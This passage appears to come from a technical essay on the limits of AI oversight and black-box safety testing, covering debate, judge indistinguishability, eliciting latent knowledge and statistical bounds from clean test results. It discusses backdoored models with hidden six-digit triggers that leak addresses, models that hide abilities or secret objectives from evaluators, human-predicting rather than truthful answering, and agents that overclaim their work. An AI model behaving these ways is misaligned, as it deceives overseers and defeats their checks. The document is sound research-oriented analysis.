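Overseers can also decide in advance which combinations of facts are suspicious. *FormalJudge* (2026) describes a system that extracts small facts from the record of an AI agent's work and applies explicit rules to them. One rule flags cases where a tool returned an error and the agent gave a substantive answer without disclosing the error. A similar rule would catch the missing tests if someone had thought to write it.

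### Narrowing a dispute to one pixel

Christiano answered the worry about wholes with a game about a picture that the judge cannot see. One player says it shows a cat because it has pointed ears. The other disagrees, so the first makes a simpler claim, for example that two lines meet at a certain angle in one corner. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, and the judge looks at that pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed an honest player could win quite easily. He took this as a sign that low-bandwidth overseers could classify images by following the same steps in reverse.

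The game is a form of debate, a method of oversight in which two AI systems argue and a human judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, tested a simple version with handwritten digits. The judge, a program, identified 59.4% of digits from six randomly chosen pixels. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when two players who could see the whole digit took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The player arguing for the wrong digit had to commit to it at the start; without this rule, the judge's accuracy was 74.4%.

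Debate could also expose the missing tests. One AI system would claim that the agent had deleted a particular test, the other would deny it, and the judge would check whether that one file still existed. The judge could do this without reading the report, because the debaters would have read all of it. But this works only if one debater finds the fault and has a reason to point it out. Irving and colleagues say that debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence that the debaters reveal must also be genuine, as the pixels were.

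In theory, the judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which one side writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to one step as wrong. The judge checks only that step. If the calculation has a million steps, the judge reads about 20 bits to learn which step is in dispute and 3 more to check it. Twenty-three bits can form about 8 million different inputs, well below Christiano's 10⁸. However, the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it is not known whether real language models would need so few bits. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical, with little testing at scale.

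### When narrowing does not work

A real debater may suspect that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows when a debater can find the mistake with little effort.

Suppose Alice defends a claim that is true if most of the published papers in a field support it. She says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she is lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. If her opponent, Bob, picks at random one of the papers she counted as supportive, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a lie. With ten independent picks, his chance of finding at least one is at least 94%.

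Now suppose Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim. One lie would make the claim false, and Bob may have to check all 50 papers to find it. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob object that Alice's case is too fragile, and she loses if he can show it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) had already dealt with arguments that are not fragile, but its guarantees hold only on average, while Li and colleagues' hold for each question. They also prove that no method which treats human judgement purely as a source of answers can check fragile arguments substantially more efficiently.

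Safety claims are often fragile in this way. For example, the claim "Nothing in this report is misleading" is false if one passage misleads. A debater who knows which one can point to it immediately, but a debater who doesn't may have to search the whole report.

Combining the pieces can also go wrong when every piece is sound. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine ten research papers that each give evidence that a new AI system is safe, but share an assumption nobody has noticed. If each paper had a 20% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. If every paper depends on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 20%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and similar methods have no satisfactory way of combining such evidence. Asking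 an AI system to pick a few key papers would make the job easier, but people would have to trust its choice.

When a task is hard to split, overseers can sometimes leave it whole and consult experts from different fields, as *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes. Each expert rules out answers within their own field, so a heart specialist might say only that a patient's illness is not a heart condition.

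### Reading less to protect confidential data

Overseers may also have to leave material unread because it is private. For example, an AI system may conclude from medical records that an employee is fit to work at heights, and the employer may want to check that conclusion. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) ask whether the employer could do this without learning anything else about the records. They prove that no method works for every task that depends on an outside judgement or measurement, even if the checking may take much longer than the task itself. The result also extends to debate.

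Checking can require asking about the secret itself. For example, to have a laboratory test a secret molecule, a checker must know the molecule's structure and give it to the laboratory. Chiesa and colleagues avoid this problem by having the laboratory or doctor digitally sign each answer. The AI system can then prove that signed answers support its conclusion without revealing the answers, though the employer must trust whoever signs them.

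### A small core of questions

A computer can carry out any calculation by repeating a few logical operations. Christiano hoped that a small set of simple questions might do the same for reasoning, so that many copies of the impoverished overseer, working together, could still solve arbitrarily difficult problems. He pointed out that if people can reason about anything at all, a sufficient set must exist, since it could include every question a person could put into words in a lifetime. Finding a small set is much harder. He estimated that his general approach, if it works, has about a 50% chance of using a set that researchers understand, and he otherwise expected it to use a messy set learned from people.

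The set would have to be small enough for people to test. It would also have to cover splitting up questions, because whoever does this is under the same limit. The answers would have to remain safe when combined, and Christiano gives an example in which they do not. The group asks what the user wants, and then which action is best according to those values. Both questions seem innocent, but together they can lead the group to pursue a mistaken guess about the user's wishes and resist correction.

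Christiano later tried to define what "good enough" would mean. Roughly, an overseer should be better informed than any sufficiently simple computation it has to judge. By human standards, an overseer limited to small inputs fails this test, because it lacks some knowledge that people can use only when they see more at once. Researchers could judge it by a more limited standard, but they would then have to show that this standard was good enough. Christiano thought the problem was subtle but probably manageable.

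## Failures that no permitted question can reveal

Suppose two AI systems respond identically to every question an overseer is permitted to ask, but only one of them has a certain fault. The overseer can't find that fault, however many permitted questions they ask, because the system without it gives the same answers.

Let P be the permitted set, and let f(q) and g(q) be the responses of systems f and g to a question q. The systems are indistinguishable on P if

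f(q) = g(q) for every q in P.

Here f(q) stands for all the responses f might give, together with their probabilities. In a conversation, q includes every earlier message.

Follow-up questions don't help distinguish f from g. Both systems give the same response to the first question, so any method of choosing the next question picks the same one for both, and they give the same response to that question too. The two records therefore match however many questions are asked. If the responses are random, each possible record is as likely with f as with g.

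The fault can be extremely serious. A model that recommends lethal doses of painkillers to anyone who asks about pain could respond to requests from the parcel company's complaints form just as a harmless model would.

The argument no longer applies if even one permitted question gets different responses. Faults often affect responses on other topics, so a model that gives dangerous medical advice may also reply oddly when a customer complains about a late insulin delivery. But the overseer still has to ask that question and notice that something is wrong with the reply.

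### Unasked questions and unrecognised answers

An invisible failure is a fault that the overseer cannot detect with any permitted question. Overseers can miss a fault because they never ask a question that produces a faulty answer, or because they get the faulty answer and cannot tell that it is faulty.

For example, an overseer might ask a model to translate a contract into Finnish, and the translation might leave out the clause on late payment. The question was permitted and the omission is visible in the translation, but an overseer who can't read Finnish won't notice it.

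A matched restriction, which limits users and testers to the same questions, protects users only from faults that permitted questions would not trigger. If a company lets customers request only Finnish translations, and tests only those, it could still deliver a translated contract with a missing clause. A restriction can even make answers harder to judge if it forbids follow-ups, such as a request to list the Finnish text's clauses in English.

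### What a judge can tell apart

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a mathematical account of what a judge, either a person or a program, can recognise. Inputs that look the same to the judge belong to the same cell, and each possible input belongs to exactly one cell. J(s) is what the judge perceives when shown s. If J(s) = J(s′), the judge must give s and s′ the same verdict.

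Mahran's example uses worked solutions to a problem. Each solution has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, which makes 20 possible solutions. A judge who reads only the final answer can sort them into only ten groups, each containing one valid and one flawed solution. Longer marking instructions don't help the judge tell the two apart if they still concern only the final answer.

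The judge tests another system by sending it a solution and accepting any reply that the judge can't tell apart from the original. Mahran calls this the echo test. Four systems take it:

| System | Reasoning | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Reads it | Reads it | Can pass every time |
| X | Ignores it | Reads it | Can pass every time |
| Y | Ignores it | Mistakes 8 for 3 | Fails on 3 or on 8 |
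| Z | Reads it | Mistakes 8 for 3 | Fails on 3 or on 8 |

Y and Z fail because they reply the same way to a solution ending in 3 and one ending in 8, and no single reply can match both. If they guessed at random, each would pass both at most a quarter of the time. If the judge sent each solution ten times, each system's chance of passing every time would be less than one in a million.

W and X can give identical replies, so the judge can't find out which of them reads the reasoning. Passing every test shows only that a system makes every distinction the judge makes, and the system may make many more. Mahran points out that harder test items don't change this, because they demand more of the system but still don't let the judge see the reasoning.

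A pass also covers only the cases in the test. If the cases come from a narrower scope S, a pass "certifies refinement on S only", which means the system makes the judge's distinctions within S but might not make them elsewhere. Suppose a rule forbids the judge from sending any solution ending in 8. Y and Z then never have to tell 8 from 3, so they can pass every remaining test. The judge now misses their failure to do so because of the rule, but would miss a failure to read the reasoning even without it.

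The theory limits what tests can show about whether a model lacks a dangerous ability. A system that makes all the distinctions a weaker system makes could, in principle, imitate the weaker one exactly. Mahran concludes that testing behaviour can show that a model makes a distinction, but can't show that it doesn't unless the model cooperates. The proof shows that such imitation is possible, but not that any model does it. A model that imitated a weaker one on every possible input would never use its extra ability unless someone changed the model. The greater concern for overseers is a model that imitates the weaker one on permitted questions but not on others.

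Real judges are less consistent than this division into cells implies. A tired reader might notice a flawed argument half the time, and Mahran leaves open how well the results extend to such cases. The echo test also measures whether a system can tell things apart, which is necessary for doing a task well but not enough, since a program that copies its input passes every echo test without understanding the input.

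### When another observer helps

A new observer helps a group tell more inputs apart only if that observer can distinguish two inputs that no one else in the group can. A second judge who reads only the reasoning sorts solutions into two cells, valid and flawed, and so makes fewer distinctions than the first judge, but together the two judges can tell all 20 solutions apart. Fifty more judges who read only final answers would add nothing, and neither would fifty runs of the same judging program if every run misses the same things.

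This is a practical problem when one language model judges another. Mahran cites research in which judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Two judges from different companies may therefore be less useful than they appear if both miss the same errors.

With the second judge present, system W can show that it reads the reasoning by returning flawed solutions as flawed. It can also hide this ability by continuing to return valid solutions, failing exactly as X does. The judges will then see that something is wrong with W's replies but won't know whether W is unable or unwilling to do better.

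The observed system may also control what an observer sees. If an AI agent writes both a report of its work and the accompanying explanation, a judge may learn nothing extra from the explanation, because the agent can make the two agree. A log that the agent can't alter is more useful, if somebody compares it with the report. Mahran proves that, under these conditions, the agent can use a source it controls to hide only what every other source misses.

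### A fault behind a six-digit code

Suppose someone has tampered with a model so that it leaks customers' addresses whenever a message contains one particular six-digit code. On all other messages, it behaves exactly like the original model. There are a million possible codes, so an overseer who tries 10,000 different ones at random, one per message, has a 1% chance of finding the right one.

Suppose someone tampers with a model so that a code containing digits triggers a failure. If a rule forbids digits in test questions, no test can include the code, and testers can't distinguish the tampered model from the original, however large their budget. If customers can type digits, one of them may enter the code by accident, and the person who planted it can enter it on purpose.

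Other restrictions, such as a limit on message length, can matter almost as much. If messages may be long, the overseer can put 1,000 codes in each and cover all million codes with 1,000 messages. Once a message causes a leak, ten more are enough to identify the code, because each can test half of the remaining codes. If each message has room for only one code, the overseer may need as many as a million messages.

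Dana Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) studies how the number of questions a learner needs to identify an unknown set depends on the kind of question allowed. The learner asks someone who always answers correctly. In one of the hardest cases, the set contains a single string of n binary digits. A learner who can only ask whether a particular string is in the set may then need 2ⁿ − 1 questions.

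An opponent who has not yet decided which string to use can answer "no" to every question while at least two strings remain. Each answer rules out only one string, and all the answers would be true of any string that remains. With a million possible strings, the learner may have to ask 999,999 questions.

Other kinds of question can find the triggering code in far fewer attempts. The learner might propose a list and ask, "Does this contain every triggering code? If not, name one that is missing." If the list contains any single code, one question is enough, because the reply either confirms that code or names the correct one.

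The learner might instead ask, "Is this exactly the set of triggering codes? If not, give an example that it gets wrong." If every proposal must name a single code, the example may be the code the learner just proposed, which rules out only that code, so the search still takes up to 999,999 questions. If the learner may also propose that no code triggers the leak, the only possible counterexample is the triggering code itself, so one question finds it. In general, a learner who may propose any set can find the right one among N possibilities with about log₂ N questions, or about 20 for a million. Restricting the form of a proposal can therefore raise the number of questions needed from one to as many as 999,999, even when the learner still has a million questions to choose from.

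Overseers rarely have anyone who can answer these more powerful questions. The developer may not know about the code, and the model may be unable to describe it or may lie about it. Asking "Which code makes you leak addresses?" is worthwhile, but a denial is good evidence only if the model can identify such a code and would report it honestly. Otherwise the overseer has to try codes and check whether the model leaks addresses.

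Being free to try any input isn't always enough either. Angluin's later paper *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* shows that if certain code-breaking problems are too hard for any fast method, then even with that freedom, no fast method can learn to predict some fairly simple kinds of program. These include logical formulas built from "and", "or" and "not".

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, generalises the code example to any fault with a rare trigger. If each random test question has a probability ε of triggering the fault, an evaluator needs 1/ε questions on average to find it. To find it with a probability of at least 1 − η, the evaluator needs

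m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε

questions. For the six-digit code, ε is one in a million, so the average is a million questions and a 95% chance takes about three million. These figures are higher than for a systematic search because random questions can repeat a code.

Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help if the triggers follow no pattern. Srivastava proves that m such questions have at most an mε chance of finding a trigger, which is again 1% for 10,000 questions. Many real faults follow a pattern, and a clever search can do much better at finding those.

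An overseer can ask for a weaker assurance. Angluin shows that random examples are enough to identify the unknown set approximately, with few errors on other examples drawn in the same way. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to n. If the code never appears in a large sample of customers' messages, it is probably rare in all of them. How rare depends on the size of the sample and how well it represents real use.

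### Truthful answers and believable answers

Somebody had to plant the six-digit code. Christiano described a fault in 2021 that ordinary training might produce without anybody intending it.

Suppose developers train an AI system to run a company and answer questions about what is happening there. They train it on questions that people can answer reliably, and reward correct answers. The system might learn a truthful policy of reporting what it believes, or a human-predicting policy of saying what a person would believe. People believe the truth about these questions, so both policies give the same answers and earn the same reward.

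Suppose an intruder enters the company's data centre, takes control of the drives that hold the surveillance logs and removes every trace of the visit. The AI system has worked out what happened. When asked whether anyone entered the data centre, it will say yes if it follows the truthful policy, but no if it follows the human-predicting policy, because a person who had read the logs would say no.

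A test limited to checkable questions can't separate the two policies, but lifting that limit may help less than one would hope. If someone has broken into the data centre and altered the logs perfectly, an overseer can ask the revealing question, hear that nobody entered, and fail to recognise the answer as false because it agrees with the logs. In Mahran's terms, this break-in and a quiet night fall in the same cell.

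Asking an uncheckable question would still have some value. If the system answered that an intruder had altered the logs, the overseer could send someone to examine the drives. If two systems gave different answers, the overseer would know that at least one of them was wrong. Some uncheckable questions become checkable later, for example when the stolen data turns up for sale. An overseer who had recorded the answers could then compare them with the new evidence.

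### Attempts to favour the truthful policy

Christiano worried that training would favour the human-predicting policy, partly because people make mistakes when they label training data. If they miss a chair behind a table and mark "four chairs" as correct, a system that detects the fifth chair loses marks for reporting it. The human-predicting policy reproduces the mistake and scores better.

The human-predicting policy may also be simpler. A system that runs a company already needs to predict people, so it can use those predictions to answer questions. To answer truthfully, it must translate its own representation of the world into human language, and that translation could be complicated.

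Christiano illustrated this by assuming that training favours policies that take fewer bits to describe. Suppose the system's knowledge of the world takes N bits to describe, perhaps a trillion, truthful translation takes another 10,000, and predicting what a person would say takes another 1,000. The totals are N + 10,000 and N + 1,000, so training would favour the human-predicting policy.

His proposal was to make the translation pay for itself. The system would contain both a truthful answerer and a human-predicting one, and its knowledge of the world would at first have a gap where its knowledge of people belongs. Training would then fill the gap with a description of people that makes the two answerers agree on the training questions. Since the truthful answerer already encodes what words mean, and people use words correctly when they answer these questions, part of the description of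 people comes free. If this saves 10,000 bits, the total is

N + 10,000 + 1,000 − 10,000 = N + 1,000,

and the two policies are level.

To put the truthful policy ahead, Christiano proposed adding questions that people get wrong at first glance but right after a slow investigation with cameras, records and help from other AI systems. A system that predicts the hasty answer will fail these questions. It could predict the result of the investigation instead, but Christiano hoped that this would take more bits to describe. If it took 2,000 bits, for example, the total would be N + 2,000, which is more than the truthful policy needs. To deal with mislabelled data, he suggested training the system only on pairs of answers where people were confident that one was better.

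Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, worked through the proposal with Christiano in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* and found several ways it could fail. One is that the step that fills the gap can enforce conditions other than agreement between the answerers, such as requiring the second half of each piece of training data to be predictable from the first. That condition alone might determine most of what the system knows, including its knowledge of language. The human-predicting policy would then get the savings without a truthful answerer.

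Hubinger tried requiring agreement on all possible inputs rather than only on the training data. The requirement can't cover questions that people wouldn't understand, since the two answerers should disagree there. The system can therefore satisfy it by describing people as understanding nothing, so that the requirement never applies. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and considered it basically fatal to that version of the proposal. He thought a possible fix was to identify questions about basic facts by a rule that doesn't mention people.

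A subtler failure is a description in which people never let complicated events happen. Nobody in the training data has lived for a million years, and predicting how such a person would behave might take many bits. A description in which people always refuse to live that long is shorter and still fits the data.

Christiano then found a related problem that his method did not seem to solve. Suppose the system uses concepts that people don't share. The easiest way to translate them into human terms may be to work out what the cameras would record, and then report what a person would infer from the recording. If someone hacked a camera to show a cat in an empty room, the system would report a cat. This could happen even in a system that has no other reason to predict people.

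These attempts concern particular methods, but Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a more general result about AI systems that pursue their goals as well as possible, even when conditions change. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, every such system that can learn to predict those mistakes ends up giving the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones.

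Perfect evaluation during training doesn't remove the risk. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect and never makes a mistake. The system might learn to recognise correct code, or it might learn to predict the engineer's labels. The difference appears only with code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce the system that predicts labels if the training method doesn't favour one system over another when both perform equally well in training.

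### Whether models generalise

The main objection to these arguments is that real models generalise. Training doesn't pick at random among all the systems that would pass a test. A model that has answered thousands of varied questions truthfully has probably learned something general about answering truthfully, so we would normally expect it to keep doing so. On this view, a model's behaviour on permitted questions is good evidence of how it would behave on the others.

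The objection is partly right, as an example shows. Suppose that before testing, an overseer thinks a model has a 45% chance of following the truthful policy, a 5% chance of following the human-predicting policy, and a 50% chance of following some other policy that gets checkable questions wrong. If the model then answers every checkable question correctly, the overseer can rule out the other policies. The two remaining chances double, to 90% for the truthful policy and 10% for the human-predicting policy.

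The odds between those two policies were 9 to 1 before the test and are still 9 to 1 after it. In symbols, with T for the truthful policy and H for the human-predicting one,

odds of T to H after testing = odds before × Pr(answers | T) / Pr(answers | H).

Both policies give the same answers, so the fraction is 1. An overseer who had started with odds of 1 to 9 would have seen the same evidence and still put a 90% chance on the human-predicting policy.

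The objection therefore holds only if training produces truthful models much more often than other models that pass the same test. Friedl and colleagues assume indifference between the two, and their result doesn't apply if training reliably favors honest systems. An overseer can't learn whether it does from answers to permitted questions, so the evidence has to come from knowledge of how training works, or from similar models whose answers to other questions somebody could check.

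The assumption is also more plausible for some faults than for others. Ordinary training is very unlikely to connect a leak to one arbitrary six-digit code, so a model that passes tests containing no digits probably doesn't have such a fault unless somebody planted it. The human-predicting policy is more likely to arise from ordinary training, because language models already learn to do something close to predicting what people will say.

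Christiano reported that many optimistic machine learning researchers expected to find a way to make models generalise honestly, while many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the approach. Hubinger was fairly hopeful. He thought developers could train a model on narrow questions where the two policies agree, then rely on it for other questions once they were confident it had learned the truthful policy. He said gaining that confidence was the hard part.

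### Whether honesty carries over

Researchers can't score answers that nobody can check, so they substitute questions whose answers they know but an ordinary overseer would not. They train a model on a different kind of question, then test it on these substitutes.

In one very successful experiment of this sort, Li, Phuong and Tan (*Spilling the Beans*, 2025) trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 385 school-level questions. The model sometimes gave a false answer, and it learned to admit this when asked whether the answer was true. The researchers then gave it long tasks with a secret objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights although they cost far more, or sending a user's location to a stranger. They instructed it to keep the objective confidential.

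When asked directly, the original model always denied having a secret objective. After the training, it nearly always admitted having one, and it confessed falsely at most 1% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secret objectives detected with the share of confessions that are correct, rose from 0 to 0.98. Further questions drew out between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. The model's honesty about facts that anyone can look up had carried over to its own aims.

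The training worked only under certain conditions. When the researchers wrote false answers for the model and trained it to admit to them, but not to produce them, its confessions were much less reliable on two tasks and revealed no details on any task. The researchers also used very difficult questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training it to call its answers wrong, when it believed they were right, removed most of the effect. Training it to call them right restored much of it. This suggests that correct labels can fail to teach honesty if the model doesn't believe them.

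The test was also easier than the problem Christiano had in mind. The secret objective was in the model's written instructions, so the model had access to it and only had to disobey the order to keep it secret. The training did make the model somewhat less obedient. When a user's instructions conflicted with the developer's, it followed the developer's 61% of the time, down from 72% before the training. A model might be less likely to reveal an aim it had acquired in training, or might be unable to describe it.

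*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method for drawing out what a model knows without human labels. The method reached 80% accuracy on a task where people managed only 60%, and did as well as training with the correct labels. This is encouraging, because an overseer who was right 60% of the time could not have checked the answers. But the method works only for concepts that are already prominent in the model. In a test designed to be impossible, the researchers counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, and the method could not discover this preference. If "what people would believe" is more prominent in a model than "what is true", such a method might draw out what people would believe instead of the truth.

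Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They argue that earlier experiments used unusually convenient data. In their own data, some other feature was more prominent than truth, one answer was much more common than the other, or some questions had no definite answer. They tried methods that need no labels and methods that train a model on easy questions and use it on hard ones. None performed reliably on any of the three challenges, and combining methods only partly helped.

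The quality of an AI agent's work is also a poor guide to how honestly it reports that work. *K-Bench* (2026) measured how AI agents handled real requests from scientists, including how often they overclaimed, for example by reporting results that didn't match the files they had produced. Assessors found overclaiming in 9.7% of assessments for a GPT-5.6 model and 32.6% for Claude Opus 5, although their overall quality scores differed by only 0.16 points. Across all the models, the rate ranged from 6.4% to 68.2%.

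Rewards based on checkable answers can even make a model less honest. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines when such rewards teach a model to bluff, or make claims it can't support. The paper offers a way to predict bluffing before training and a training schedule that avoids it. The experiments used small models on an artificial task, a coding task and school mathematics, and the researchers have not tested the prediction on larger models or open-ended questions.

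## Test distributions and what a clean result shows

Most faults are easier to find than one hidden behind a single six-digit code. Some permitted questions trigger them at least occasionally, so an overseer who asks enough questions will probably see a failure. A clean result, meaning a set of tests with no failures, is therefore evidence that failures are rare. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of tests and on how closely the test distribution (how often each kind of question appears in testing) resembles the deployment distribution (how often each kind arises in real use).

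### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a proportion p of the questions in a test distribution, and an evaluator draws n questions from that distribution independently. The chance that the system passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1% and n is 3,000, the chance is about 5%, and a higher failure rate would make it lower still. An evaluator who gets 3,000 passes can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%. For any large n, the limit is

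p ≈ ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is Srivastava's formula for finding rare triggers, solved for the failure rate that an evaluator can rule out with a given number of tests.

"95% confidence" means that if the failure rate were 0.1% or more, this test would give a clean result at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this system has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 0.1%, because that chance also depends on how likely a high failure rate seemed before the test.

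Engineers used this kind of reasoning long before language models existed. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, mention the emergency shutdown computer at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Testers put it through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it would fail in no more than one in 1,000. The method assumes that the tests mirror real use, that they are independent, and that testers recognise every failure. At a nuclear plant, it is fairly easy to keep the tests independent, because the computer resets after each one, and to recognise failures, because the right response to an emergency is to shut down the reactor.

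Both are harder with a language model. If graders notice only half of the failures, the limit doubles to about 6/n. Tests may also be less independent than they look. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that passes one will probably pass the rest. No failures in 520 independent prompts would put the failure rate below 0.57%. If the prompts came in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group, they would carry about as much information as 153 independent prompts, and the limit would rise to roughly 2%.

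Evaluators also have to decide what counts as one test. Kaur's example is Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes draw a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which matters more to users.

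### From test questions to real use

The rule of three applies only to the distribution from which the evaluator drew the questions. To extend it to real use, we need to know how the two distributions differ.

Let a(q) be the share of test questions that are question q, b(q) its share of questions in real use, and h(q) the chance that the system fails on it. The failure rate in testing is

t = Σ a(q)h(q),

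where the sum covers the permitted questions. The failure rate in real use, r, is the sum of b(q)h(q) over all questions, permitted or not.

Let w be the largest factor by which real use over-represents any permitted question. Then b(q) is at most w × a(q) for every permitted question, so together these questions contribute at most wt to r. Let δ be the share of real use that the restriction excludes. The tests give no information about these questions, and in the worst case the system fails on all of them, which contributes δ. Therefore

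r ≤ wt + δ.

Suppose a pharmacy tests a chatbot with 3,000 questions, of which 10% are about doses. In real use, 20% of customers' questions are about doses, so w = 2. Another 1% are about overdoses, which the testing contract excludes, so δ = 1%. The chatbot passes every test, which puts t below 0.1%. The limit on failures in real use is then

2 × 0.1% + 1% = 1.2%.

The factor of 2 covers the case where all the failures involve doses. A failure rate of 0.1% across the whole test would then mean that 1% of dose questions fail. Dose questions make up 20% of real use, so the failure rate in real use would be 0.2%.

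More testing soon stops helping:

| Clean tests | Limit from permitted questions | Limit for real use |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 30,000 | 0.02% | 1.02% |
| 300,000 | 0.002% | 1.002% |

The limit never falls below 1%, however many tests the pharmacy runs. If customers ask a million questions, 10,000 of them will be about overdoses, and the tests can't rule out that all 10,000 answers will be wrong.

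The chatbot will probably do better than that. If the pharmacy had good evidence from elsewhere that the chatbot fails on at most a fifth of overdose questions, those questions would add only 0.2%, and the limit after 3,000 tests would be 0.4%. The pharmacy could also make the restriction matched by having software send every overdose question straight to a pharmacist. If the software caught them all, δ would be zero.

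### When the estimates of real use are wrong

The pharmacy needs to know what customers ask to calculate w and δ, and it may not know this before launch. Bishop and Povyakalo's example shows how much a wrong guess can matter. Testers run 3,000 clean tests on five types of emergency, but only six of those tests concern the rarest type. If this type makes up 0.2% of real emergencies, as it does of the tests, the limit is about 0.1%. If it makes up 10.2%, then w is 51 and the limit rises to 5.1%, though this method is cautious and an exact calculation gives 4.0%. Another 300 clean tests of the rarest type would lower the limit to about 0.2%, even if that type made up 10.2% of real emergencies.

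This remedy works only for questions that testers are allowed to ask. If they are not allowed to test the rarest type at all, that type's entire share of real use counts toward δ.

People who want a system to fail can raise w much further. They look for the question most likely to cause a failure and then ask it as often as they like, so its frequency among ordinary customers is a poor guide to how often the system will face it.

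Published safety benchmarks differ visibly from ordinary use. Kaur compared two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the average similarity was 0.18 within the benchmarks and 0.057 between the benchmarks and the real requests. These figures don't provide a value for w. The benchmarks were designed to resemble the requests of people who misuse chatbots, and they may do so, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of such requests to compare them with. Kaur notes that, without an assumption that links the two distributions, such as values for w and δ, a clean benchmark result puts no limit on failures in real use.

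Announcing what a test leaves out may also affect how developers prepare for it. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model testing as a game in which a developer tries to get the highest score. If the developer knows the exact set of tasks, it has no reason to improve the system on anything else. If the evaluator draws tasks at random and keeps them private, the developer does best by preparing for everything it thinks might come up. A published restriction weakens the incentive to prepare broadly, because the developer knows the excluded questions won't come up.

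### How much evidence a clean result carries

Whether a limit such as 0.57% is low enough depends on the harm. Kaur measures how much a clean result should change an evaluator's belief about a given harm rate.

Kaur compares two possibilities. Either the model produces harmful output at a rate p, or it does so at half that rate. A clean result is likelier at the lower rate, so it shifts the odds in that direction. The odds of the higher rate are multiplied by

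Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

The evidence in bits is the size of log₂ Λ. One bit halves the odds of the higher rate, and two bits quarter them.

Kaur applied this to 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench. The last column below converts the figures into probabilities for an evaluator who initially thinks the two rates are equally likely.

| Higher harm rate | Evidence from 520 clean prompts | Remaining chance of the higher rate |
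|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.779 bits | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.375 bits | 43.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.004 bits | 49.9% |

A clean result on all 520 prompts is strong evidence against a harm that occurs in about 1% of responses, but almost no evidence against one that occurs in 0.001%, because a model with the rarer harm would very probably pass every prompt anyway.

The figures depend on which rates of harm are compared. If a rate of 0.1% were compared with a rate of zero, the evidence would double to about 0.75 bits. That would still leave a 37% chance that the true rate is 0.1%.

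When harm is rare, a single harmful response can be much more informative than a clean result. If an evaluator is comparing failure rates of 0.001% and 0.0005%, one failure in 520 prompts provides 0.996 bits of evidence for the higher rate, about 266 times as much as a clean result provides against it. But if the rates are 1% and 0.5%, one failure is evidence for the lower rate. The evaluator would expect about five failures at 1% and two or three at 0.5%, so a result as low as one is more likely at 0.5%.

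To cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 10, an evaluator needs 458 clean prompts if that rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1% and 460,514 if it is 0.001%. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the two rates equally likely. It should then want the odds to fall by a factor of 100, which takes 915 clean prompts at 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

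Better questions can provide more evidence than a larger number of questions. Suppose a red team's campaign would elicit harmful behavior from 90% of the riskier models and 10% of the safer ones. If the campaign finds nothing, that result provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is one of the safer ones, as much as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of the safer models, finding nothing provides only about 0.6 bits. To know which case applies, the red team has to try its methods on models whose faults it already knows.

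If the riskier and safer models differ only in how they respond to excluded questions, Λ is 1, and a clean result is no evidence of which model was tested.

### Tests in which every tool works

People sometimes restrict a test unintentionally through the way they build it. An AI agent relies on tools such as databases and search engines, and most benchmarks for agents use tools that work. In real use, a database may time out or return a record that is years old.

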